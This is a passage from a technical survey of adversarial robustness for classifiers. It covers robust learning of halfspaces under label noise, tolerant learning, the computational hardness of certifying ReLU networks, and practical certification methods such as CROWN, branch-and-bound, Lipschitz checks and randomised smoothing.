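The published proof of this version has a weak step. The planted points only restrict each coefficient of the learned polynomial to between about a quarter and twice its intended value. The proof then treats the maxima of the intended and learned polynomials as equal up to a constant factor, which doesn't follow because terms can cancel. Take 100 coordinates in two groups of 50, with intended coefficients of -6 between the groups and -1 within them. The maximum over sign vectors is 12,550. If every coefficient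 is -1.8 instead, each is within its allowed range, but the maximum is only 90. Planting points further from the origin, where a perturbation of size delta matters less, could restrict the coefficients much more tightly and would probably repair the proof. The results for gamma = 1 don't depend on this step.

None of these theorems excludes an improper learner, which could output something other than a quadratic classifier.

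### Learning halfspaces from noisy labels

Real labels contain mistakes, so often no classifier has zero robust error. In the mildest model, random classification noise, some halfspace has zero robust error on the correct labels, and each label is then flipped independently with probability q < 1/2. Even the correct halfspace then has robust error of at least q. Montasser and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches robust error q + ε for any lp norm, at radius c·delta for any fixed c between 0 and 1.

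The hinge loss doesn't work well here because its average can be higher for robust points than for fragile ones. Let s be the signed distance of a point from the boundary, positive if the halfspace agrees with the unflipped label, and scale the hinge loss so that it reaches zero at s = delta. With a flip probability of q = 0.1, a point at s = 10·delta has an average loss of 1.1, because a flipped label there has a loss of 11. A point on the boundary has an average loss of only 1.

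Montasser and colleagues fix this by letting the loss continue to fall beyond delta, with a gentler slope:

- (1 - λ)(1 - s/delta) for s ≤ delta
- λ(1 - s/delta) for s > delta

Flipping a label changes the sign of s. If λ equals q, the gains from correct labels and the losses from flipped ones cancel beyond delta, so every point there has the same average loss, 2q(1 - q). For q = 0.1 this is 0.18, compared with 0.9 on the boundary. The algorithm sets λ slightly above q and uses a gradient method to minimise the average loss, which is convex.

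In the agnostic model, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner aims for a robust error close to OPT, the lowest that any halfspace achieves. This is computationally intractable for lp norms with p ≥ 2. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore accept a slightly smaller radius and a slightly larger error, such as a robust error of at most 1.1·OPT + ε at radius 0.9·delta. They also assume that all inputs have norm at most 1.

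Their algorithm uses an online learner, which updates its halfspace after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on data that some halfspace classifies robustly. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random example on which the current halfspace fails and feeds it to the online learner. The best halfspace may fail on this example too. But if the current halfspace has an error above 1.1·OPT, at least one in eleven of its failures is on an example that the best halfspace gets right. If the best halfspace gets every picked example right, the run must end within M steps with a halfspace whose error is at most 1.1·OPT. Such runs are rare, so the algorithm repeats the process about 2^O(M) times.

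For l2 perturbations, M is of order 1/delta², and the running time is 2^O(1/delta²) times a polynomial in n and 1/ε. For l-infinity perturbations, M also has a factor of log n, which raises the time to n^O(1/delta²). At delta = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a proper learner can't do much better in the l-infinity case, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm substantially faster than exponential time can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Under this assumption, proper agnostic learning is harder for l-infinity perturbations than for l2 ones.

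### Tolerant learning

Tolerant learning also compares errors at two different radii, but its purpose is to save data. It requires that

robust error of the output at delta ≤ lowest robust error in the class at delta + t, plus ε,

where t > 0 is the tolerance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues credit the idea to Ashtiani and colleagues (2022), whose algorithm was improper and covered only balls. They extend it to arbitrary perturbation sets and show that a proper learner succeeds if the class is regular. Roughly, this means that every point lies in some ball, not too small, on which the classifier is constant. Halfspaces are regular, and so are many classes with smooth boundaries.

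If the class has VC dimension v and the perturbation sets have l2 diameter at most D, the number of examples they need is of order

v·n·log(n·D/(ε·t·η))/ε².

This grows only linearly in v, whereas the guarantee without tolerance can be exponential in v. Because the tolerance is inside the logarithm, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 adds little to the data needed. The reduction in data doesn't extend to computation, however. A learner that can explore a perturbation set only by sampling points from it may need on the order of (D/t)ⁿ samples.

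### Making polynomial regression robust

The agnostic algorithms above allow any distribution of inputs. Lange and Vasilyan take a different approach, which assumes that the inputs follow a subgaussian, isotropic, log-concave distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, and uses l2 perturbations. Under these assumptions, a halfspace has a boundary volume of at most a constant times delta.

The best general algorithm for agnostic learning in this setting is polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial p of degree about 1/ε² to the labels by minimising the average of |p(x) - y|, and outputs sgn(p(x) - t) for some threshold t between -1 and 1. This classifier's standard error is within ε of the best halfspace's, and the algorithm takes about n^(1/ε²) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

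But the output is a high-degree PTF, which may be fragile even though the halfspaces it competes with aren't. At ε = 0.1 the degree is about 100, high enough to allow the fragile product of 100 coordinates described earlier. Lange and Vasilyan add three steps to keep the output from being fragile.

The first change adds two constraints to the regression. The polynomial p must have low noise sensitivity, so that random perturbations rarely change its value much. The share of isolated points, where most random perturbations would change the label, must also be small. Both requirements can be written as convex constraints, so the regression remains a convex problem. A good solution still exists because a known polynomial approximation to the best halfspace satisfies both.

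Next, Lange and Vasilyan turn p into a classifier. A random threshold t gives low error, low noise sensitivity and few isolated points on average, but perhaps no single threshold achieves all three. Averaging over about 1/ε² thresholds would work, but using each one in its own region of space would create too many new boundaries. Since there are three quantities to control, four thresholds are enough: by Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in three-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most four of them. Lange and Vasilyan find the four thresholds and their weights by linear programming. They then divide the space along a random direction into four parallel slabs, whose probabilities equal the weights, and use one threshold in each slab.

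Finally, a local corrector, which is a form of randomised smoothing, estimates how often random noise changes the label of x and flips the label if it does so too often. To see why this protects against an adversary, suppose that x gets the majority label of its noisy copies, and that the noise has standard deviation delta in each coordinate. Moving x by delta changes the probability of either label by at most 0.383, because the noise distributions centred on the original and moved points overlap. If noise changes the label of x less than 10% of the time, the minority label has a probability below 0.483 everywhere within delta of x, so the majority label is the same throughout the ball. Low noise sensitivity guarantees that few points reach the 10% limit, and because few points are isolated, the corrector adds little error.

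The final classifier has a standard error within O(ε) of the best halfspace's and a boundary volume of O(delta + ε). Its delta-robust error is at most the sum of the two. The running time is still about n^(1/ε²), which is polynomial for any fixed ε but infeasible in practice. At n = 784 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10²⁸⁹ steps.

The classifier's structure also makes its robustness checkable. A company that trains a model for a customer could plant a hidden weakness that the customer has no efficient way to detect. Lange and Vasilyan describe a verifier that takes a classifier and a point x, and rejects whenever some point within delta of x gets a different label. If their algorithm produced the classifier, the verifier accepts all but an O(delta + ε) fraction of points. The deterministic version relies on the unproved assumption that P = BPP, meaning that randomness does not let polynomial-time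 algorithms solve more decision problems. Without that assumption, the customer can carry out a part of the construction that needs no training data, and accept a small probability that the verifier is unsound. The verifier checks only robustness, so the customer still has to trust the company's claim about standard error or test it on fresh labelled data.

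## Why exact certification of neural networks is hard

Lange and Vasilyan's classifier comes with an efficient robustness check, but an ordinary trained neural network does not. Exactly certifying a ReLU network is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network. The network's score is linear on each of many regions of the input space. An exact certifier could check these regions one at a time, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

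### One linear programme per region

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number t, and outputs max(t, 0). Each layer of units takes its inputs from the layer before, and the score g(x) is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs plus a constant. The classifier sgn(g(x)) is a threshold function.

A unit is active at x if its sum t is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. The inputs that share the same set of active units form a region. Within this region, each active unit outputs its sum and each inactive unit outputs 0, so the score is a linear function of x. The region and the l-infinity ball both have flat sides, so finding the lowest score in their overlap is a linear programme.

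A network with k units has 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰ for k = 300. Many combinations occur at no input, but the number that do occur can still be exponential. For example, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(-t), so 2n units can compute |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, which is linear on 2ⁿ regions, one for each pattern of signs. Depth can have the same effect with a single input. The function

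2·ReLU(x) - 4·ReLU(x - 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Twenty copies in a row, each taking the previous one's output, use only 40 units but have more than a million linear pieces.

Enumeration works for networks with one hidden layer and very few inputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, used it to maximise the output of networks with 3 inputs and 32 hidden units over a box. The maximum occurs where three planes meet, and the candidates are the 6 faces of the box and the 32 planes where a hidden unit switches on or off. There are 8,436 ways to choose three of these 38 planes. With 784 inputs and 784 hidden units, the same method would have to check more than 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations.

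A network can have many regions and still be easy to certify. The sum |x₁| + … + |xₙ| has 2ⁿ regions, but its minimum and maximum over a box can be found one coordinate at a time. Showing that no general shortcut exists requires a reduction from a problem already known to be hard.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Satisfiability is NP-complete even for formulas of m clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins at most three literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Wurm turns such a formula into a ReLU network M with one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. He uses the network to study backdoors and other security properties. The application to delta-robustness below is not from his paper, but it follows quickly from his lemma.

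The network has three steps:

1. For each variable a with input xₐ, the literal "a" gets the value 2·ReLU(xₐ - 1/2) - 2·ReLU(xₐ - 1). This is 0 up to xₐ = 1/2, rises to 1 at xₐ = 1 and stays there. The literal "not a" gets the mirror image, 2·ReLU(1/2 - xₐ) - 2·ReLU(-xₐ), which is 1 up to xₐ = 0 and falls to 0 at xₐ = 1/2.
2. For each clause, the network adds the values of its literals to get a sum s and computes ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1), which is s capped at 1.
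3. The output M(x) is the sum of the clause values.

At a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, true literals have value 1 and false ones have value 0. A clause therefore has value 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, so M counts the satisfied clauses. At the centre, where every input is 1/2, every literal has value 0, so M = 0.

An input that is not a corner can't do better than the corner it rounds to. Suppose we round each coordinate to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment violates a clause, every literal in that clause is false. A false literal "a" means that xₐ ≤ 1/2, and a false literal "not a" means that xₐ > 1/2. In both cases the literal's value at x is 0, so the violated clause adds nothing to M(x). Every other clause adds at most 1, so M(x) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

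Now take the classifier

sgn(m - 1/2 - M(x)),

and ask whether the centre, with label +1, is robust at l-infinity radius 1/2. The ball is the whole cube, and the score at the centre is m - 1/2, so the centre has the correct label.

- If the formula is satisfiable, M = m at some corner. The score there is -1/2, so the centre is not robust.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least one clause, so M ≤ m - 1 everywhere. The score is never below 1/2, so the centre is robust.

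The centre is therefore robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a polynomial-time certifier that is always right would decide satisfiability in polynomial time. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with only 1,200 hidden units, but the cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

### A formula with two clauses

For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. Here m = 2, so the classifier is sgn(1.5 - M).

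| Input (xₐ, x_b) | Value of (a or b) | Value of (not a or not b) | M | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | -0.5 | -1 |

The satisfying assignment (1, 0) is a counterexample, so the centre is not robust at radius 1/2. The centre's margin is 0.375. At (0.5 + t, 0.5 - t), M equals 4t, which reaches 1.5 at t = 0.375, and M does not reach 1.5 at a smaller distance in any other direction.

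For the unsatisfiable formula "a and not a", no input makes both clause values positive. M therefore never exceeds 1, and the score is at least 0.5 everywhere.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the bound M ≤ m - 1 holds outside the cube too, so the centre has no counterexample at any distance and its margin is infinite. If the formula is satisfiable, the margin is below 1/2. An approximation algorithm like the one for quadratic scores could distinguish these two cases whatever its factor gamma, and would therefore decide satisfiability. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the margins of all ReLU networks within any factor.

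### Reachability and certification

Katz and colleagues (2017), who introduced the Reluplex verifier, gave the original hardness proof. They considered reachability, the problem of deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints has an output that satisfies others. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the extended paper by Sälzer and Lange, points out flaws in both halves of the 2017 argument that reachability is NP-complete.

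To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input can always be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed which units are active, as in the argument described earlier, which supplies the missing bound on the number of digits.

The hardness proof needed a part of the network that accepts only inputs close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x + ε - 1) and required the result to be between 0 and ε. In fact every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. The replacement by Sälzer and Lange,

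ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2,

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had a different repair for this half in a later version of their paper.

Reachability is NP-complete, while certification is coNP-complete. Searching for a counterexample in an l-infinity ball is a reachability question in which the allowed inputs form a box, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, so the search is in NP. Its hardness doesn't follow from that of reachability, since a special case can be easier than the general problem, but the formula network gives a direct proof. Strictly speaking, it is this search that is NP-complete, though papers often use the term for robustness verification itself, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) does.

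### Smaller and simpler networks

Limiting a network's depth doesn't make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that reachability remains NP-hard with only one hidden layer. A network that Soltanalian describes gives a similar short proof for certification. It computes the sum of |xᵢ - xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, using two ReLU units per edge. The sum is convex in each coordinate, so it reaches its maximum over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ at a corner, where it equals the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and those at 1. For K > 0, the classifier sgn(K - Σ|xᵢ - xⱼ|) is therefore robust at the centre at radius 1/2 exactly when no division of the graph cuts more than K edges. Deciding whether this holds is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

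Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability remains NP-hard even when a network's weights and constants are limited to 0, one positive number and one negative number. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, because that also bounds the number of combinations of active units.

Narrow networks can make up for their width with depth. Bournez and colleagues show that reachability is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. They also study what happens when such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as can happen when a network controls a machine step by step. The difficulty then depends on the limit T on the number of steps:

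- if the running time may grow with T itself, the problem is NP-complete;
- if T is an ordinary binary number, so that 30 digits can stand for a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponentially long evidence and checking time;
- with no limit, no algorithm can solve the problem at all.

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and stores the machine's memory in the digits of a few numbers. Bournez and colleagues write these numbers in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers that start with different digits, so a continuous function can read off the first digit. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number. Most inputs in a box aren't valid codes, so the network uses its fourth coordinate to flag any invalid digit it reads.

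An ordinary classifier runs once on each input, so the results for unlimited steps don't apply to it.

Binarised networks use units that output only +1 or -1. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, report that deciding whether some input makes such a network output +1 is NP-complete. So is deciding whether an adversary can change the label by freely choosing every pixel inside a rectangular window.

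If the adversary must give all the pixels in the window the same value c, the problem takes polynomial time. For a fixed window position, the sum in each first-layer unit is linear in c, so the unit changes its output at most once as c increases. Later layers depend on c only through these outputs. We therefore need to test only the values of c at which some unit changes and one value in each interval between them. A window of 10 by 10 pixels has 361 positions in a 28 by 28 image, so a network with 500 first-layer units needs at most about 360,000 tests. This method doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks, which can have exponentially many linear pieces along a line.

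### Other activation functions and finite precision

The argument for membership in NP applies to every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. Reachability is at least as hard for smooth activation functions. According to Wurm, it is ∃ℝ-hard for the usual S-shaped functions and for every nonlinear polynomial. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and may be larger.

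For activation functions such as tanh, an exact answer also involves exponentials, and Bournez and colleagues say that whether an algorithm can always find one depends on contested hypotheses. Allowing a small tolerance avoids this. The problem is then to distinguish networks that can get within some distance of the target outputs from networks that can't get within twice that distance. Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions, even with at most six units in each layer.

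Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that reachability stays NP-complete for networks that run in a given fixed-point or floating-point format. The hardness therefore doesn't come from the unlimited precision of real numbers, which computers lack. The hardness proof carries over because it uses only weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which any reasonable format can represent.

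Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that a version of the problem with finite precision is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP. Alsmann and colleagues argue that the higher complexity arises when the constraints can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the input, rather than from finite precision itself. Robustness at a point needs only linear constraints. For these, they report NP-completeness even when the number of bits is part of the input, although their proof that the problem is in NP relies on a bound for exact arithmetic that may not hold with rounding.

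A robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also fail for the network as it actually runs, because rounding errors can add up across the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. Verifying the actual program could avoid this problem, but general software verifiers aren't yet good at it. On 912 pieces of neural network code, eight such tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%.

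### Random and adversarial changes to the weights

The networks that are hard to certify may depend on finely tuned weights, in which case adding a little random noise to the weights might make them easy to certify. The simplex method for linear programming behaves similarly. It can take exponentially many steps on specially built problems, but its expected running time is polynomial after small random changes to the numbers in the problem. Averaging over such changes is called smoothed analysis.

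Soltanalian proves that exact certification has no guarantee of this kind, even for networks with one hidden layer. The original weights and constants lie between -1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

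The formula network above isn't enough to prove this, because its lowest score is either -1/2 or at least 1/2 however many clauses there are, while the total effect of the noise can grow with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas where either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard.

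He builds a network whose maximum over the cube is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. With m clauses, this maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3·m if no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of m/60, or about 0.017·m, on each side. By his bounds, the largest shift that the noise causes anywhere in the cube is at most about 0.009·m on average. The gap and the noise grow at the same rate, so the gap remains larger than the average shift in large networks. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(-m/8), which is less than 0.04% for 64 clauses.

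Wurm considers an adversary who can change the weights as well as the input. Even if each weight can move only within a tiny interval, deciding whether the outputs can meet given linear conditions is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even if every unit just outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, in which case certification with fixed weights is a linear programme. The extra difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights by unknown values, which makes the problem nonlinear. The proof requires some weights to be shared between two places in the network, as they are in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open the case without shared weights.

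### Trained networks

All these results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to certify. Soltanalian says his result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to certify. He adds noise to the weights of a network built to be difficult, which is very different from training a network on data.

A trained network may be easier to certify partly because many of its units stay active, or stay inactive, throughout a small ball. Each unit that can switch at most doubles the number of cases. If 20 out of 10,000 units can switch inside the ball, certification needs at most 2²⁰, or about a million, linear programmes. In the formula network, by contrast, half of the units that compute literals switch exactly at the centre.

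Certification can still be hard when the radius is small. The hardness proof used a radius of 1/2, but the construction can be shrunk around the centre. Multiplying the input weights by about 16 and adjusting the constants brings the radius down to 8/255, and the resulting network is just as hard to certify.

Manino and colleagues report that the best verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can check the robustness of some networks with more than a million units, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for a large CIFAR-100 network from a 2024 verification competition, using a branch-and-bound verifier whose worst-case running time is exponential. This shows that such a problem can be tractable, but not how often.

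## How robust error is bounded in practice

Exact certification is coNP-complete, so researchers seldom compute a neural network's delta-robust error exactly. Instead, they bound it on a test set, using successful attacks for the lower bound and certificates for the upper bound.

### Counting failures and certificates

Suppose a network mislabels 10% of the test points, an attack succeeds on another 30%, and a verifier certifies 45%. The mislabelled and successfully attacked points, 40% in total, count as robust errors, and the certified points do not. The remaining 15% are undecided, so the robust error on this test set lies between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack or a better verifier can only narrow this range. If there are 10,000 test points, the earlier sampling bound widens the range by 1.4 percentage points at each end for the robust error on the whole distribution.

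The lower bound on robust error comes from successful attacks, which are easy to check. The upper bound comes from certificates, which are only as reliable as the proof and software behind them. An input may still be vulnerable after an attack fails, or robust after certification fails.

A certificate must also be for the correct label to lower the bound on robust error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives figures for a CIFAR-10 network at an l2 radius of 0.141. The predicted label is provably constant within this radius for 46.1% of the test images, which limits the boundary volume to at most 53.9%. Only 36.0% of the images are also labelled correctly, so the certified accuracy is 36.0% and the robust error is at most 64.0%. Attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% of the images, so for about a fifth of the test set it is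 unknown whether the label can change within the radius.

### How much a gradient search can miss

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-and-project attack, steps in the direction that lowers the score margin fastest. Each step takes only a few runs of the network, but the search can stall. For the quadratic classifier built from a triangle, the gradient at the origin is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. Starting from random points helps but doesn't guarantee success.

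Awasthi and colleagues measured how much PGD missed on a small network in 2019. They adapted their semidefinite relaxation to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using the identity

ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2.

The adversary maximises a sum in which some absolute values have positive coefficients and others negative. The negative terms are easy to handle because maximising -|t| is a convex problem. For the positive terms, |t| equals the largest value of s·t over all s between -1 and 1. Since t is linear in the perturbation z, this produces products of the unknowns sⱼ and zᵢ. The relaxation replaces both kinds of unknown with vectors, as it did for quadratic scores.

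Each sⱼ must stay between -1 and 1, so Awasthi and colleagues change the rounding step. They multiply the random part of each sⱼ by a small number and divide the random part of each zᵢ by the same number. This keeps the average of each product the same but makes the perturbations larger. To keep the perturbations inside the intended box, they solved the relaxation at only 7% of the full radius in their experiment.

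The network had 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, and was trained on MNIST with PGD attacks at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Awasthi and colleagues split the test images by whether PGD succeeded, and tried the semidefinite attack on random samples from each group. It succeeded on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 where PGD had failed. If the robust error measured with PGD were 50%, adding the images it missed at this rate would raise the estimate to about 65%.

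The count of 244 is probably too low, because the attack aimed only at the class with the second-highest score. But running it on all 10,000 MNIST test images would have taken 23 days on a desktop computer, at about 200 seconds per image. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since AutoAttack and other combinations of attacks have replaced a single PGD search as the standard test. It is still a good example of a lower bound that was far from tight.

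### Interval bounds

The certificate that takes the least computation tracks a range for every value in the network. At the input, each coordinate ranges from xᵢ - delta to xᵢ + delta. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible value uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit turns a range from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). If the score's final range is entirely positive, a point with label +1 is robust.

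The classifier sgn(0.5 + ReLU(x) - x) is robust at x = 0 with label +1 and delta = 1, because its true minimum score within that distance is 0.5. The score is 0.5 for x ≥ 0, where ReLU(x) cancels x, and 0.5 - x, which is larger, for x < 0.

The interval method gives ReLU(x) a range from 0 to 1 and -x a range from -1 to 1. The lowest sum is 0.5 + 0 - 1 = -0.5, so the method gives no certificate. This value requires ReLU(x) = 0 and x = 1 at the same time, which is impossible. The method bounds the two terms separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

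The loss of precision can grow with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer computing x₁ + x₂ and x₁ - x₂, with both inputs between -1 and 1. Adding the two outputs gives 2x₁, which lies between -2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives -4 to 4. With ten such layers in a row, each pair of layers doubles both inputs, so the true range is -32 to 32. The intervals double at every layer and reach -1,024 to 1,024, which is 32 times too wide.

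### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU unit's sum t ranges from l to u. If the range doesn't cross zero, the unit is already linear throughout the ball and nothing is lost. If it does, the unit's output lies between two lines:

λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t - l)/(u - l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU curve.

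To find a lower bound on the score, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, and the dual-norm formula for halfspaces gives its minimum over the ball.

In the example, ReLU(x) has a positive coefficient, so the score is at least

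0.5 + λx - x = 0.5 - (1 - λ)x.

Over the interval from -1 to 1, this is lowest at x = 1, where it equals λ - 0.5. With λ = 0 the bound is -0.5, no better than the interval bound. With λ = 1 it is 0.5, the exact minimum, which certifies the point.

The choice of slope therefore matters a great deal. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, fixes the slopes in advance, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts each unit's slope λ by gradient ascent. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor optimiser can weaken the certificate but cannot invalidate it.

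The ranges l and u also affect the bounds, since a wider range moves the upper line further from the ReLU curve. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried plain intervals for some of these intermediate ranges, which changed the final bounds by more than 700 on a six-layer digit classifier from a verification competition.

### Branch-and-bound

Some networks defeat even the best choice of slopes. Take the score

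0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) - ReLU(x + 0.5),

again at x = 0 with label +1 and delta = 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The sum x + 0.5 ranges from -0.5 to 1.5, so the upper line for the last unit is 0.75(x + 1). Using λ for the slope of the other unit's lower line, the score is at least

0.6 + 2λx - 0.75(x + 1).

The best slope is λ = 0.375, which cancels x and gives a bound of -0.15. The relaxation can't certify the point.

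Branch-and-bound splits the problem according to whether a unit is active. Splitting on the last unit gives two cases:

- If x is below -0.5, that unit outputs 0, and the score is at least 0.6.
- If x is at least -0.5, the unit outputs x + 0.5 exactly. With λ = 0.5, the rest of the score is at least 0.6 + x - x - 0.5 = 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the point is robust. If a case remains undecided, the algorithm splits it again on another unit. Once every unit has a fixed state, the score is linear and the answer is exact. With enough time, branch-and-bound therefore either certifies the point or finds a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential.

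α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with branch-and-bound. It adds the condition for each split to the linear bounds through a Lagrange multiplier, so it doesn't have to solve a linear programme for each case, and it can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that it won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024. The 2020 winner was nnenum, which switches between cheap and expensive ways of representing sets of values.

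Memory limits verification as well as speed does. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier also has to store its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights during branch-and-bound. In practice, each image gets a time limit, and any image still undecided when time runs out counts towards the upper bound on robust error.

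### Networks with small Lipschitz constants

Another approach is to make the Lipschitz bound on the margin useful by training the network to keep the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants small without bringing the scores of different classes too close together. Murray's certifier takes such a network and checks, for each competing class, that the score gap at x is larger than delta times a Lipschitz constant for that gap. The constants are the same for every input, so each certificate after the first takes only a few milliseconds.

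For l2 perturbations, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The calculation has to approach this norm from above, since an underestimate would produce false certificates. Gram iteration does this, but power iteration, the usual method, approaches the norm from below.

Gram iteration bounds a matrix's spectral norm from above using the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this gives √5 ≈ 2.236, while the true norm is 2. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so one can apply the same formula to the product and take a square root to get a new bound. The product has 4 and 1 on the diagonal, which gives √(√17) ≈ 2.031. Another round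 gives about 2.001, which is still an upper bound.

The best certificate depends on how the network was trained. On a Lipschitz-trained network for Fashion-MNIST, Murray's Lipschitz check certified the correct label for 79.5% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.25. DeepPoly, a linear relaxation, certified 49.4%, even though it had to cover only the l-infinity box that fits inside that l2 ball. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly certified more images than the Lipschitz check (41.3% versus 36.0%), but it again had the smaller set to cover.

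### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't examine the network's internal structure at all. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a new classifier that outputs the label f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability p above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then outputs A everywhere within an l2 distance of

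σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, credit this guarantee to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

The formula comes from the worst case, in which f outputs A on one side of a hyperplane and another label on the other. Only the noise perpendicular to the hyperplane matters, and it has standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy of x lands on the A side with probability p, then x is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the hyperplane, and moving x that far toward it lowers the probability to 1/2. For any other region with the same p, the probability falls no faster, so A keeps its majority throughout the ball.

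Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method uses a statistical lower bound on p from random samples. This bound limits the radius even when every noisy copy gets the same label. The table shows the limit at 99.9% confidence with σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all labelled A | Lower bound on p | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

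Lin and colleagues say that certifying an input usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the table), because the sample may be unrepresentative.

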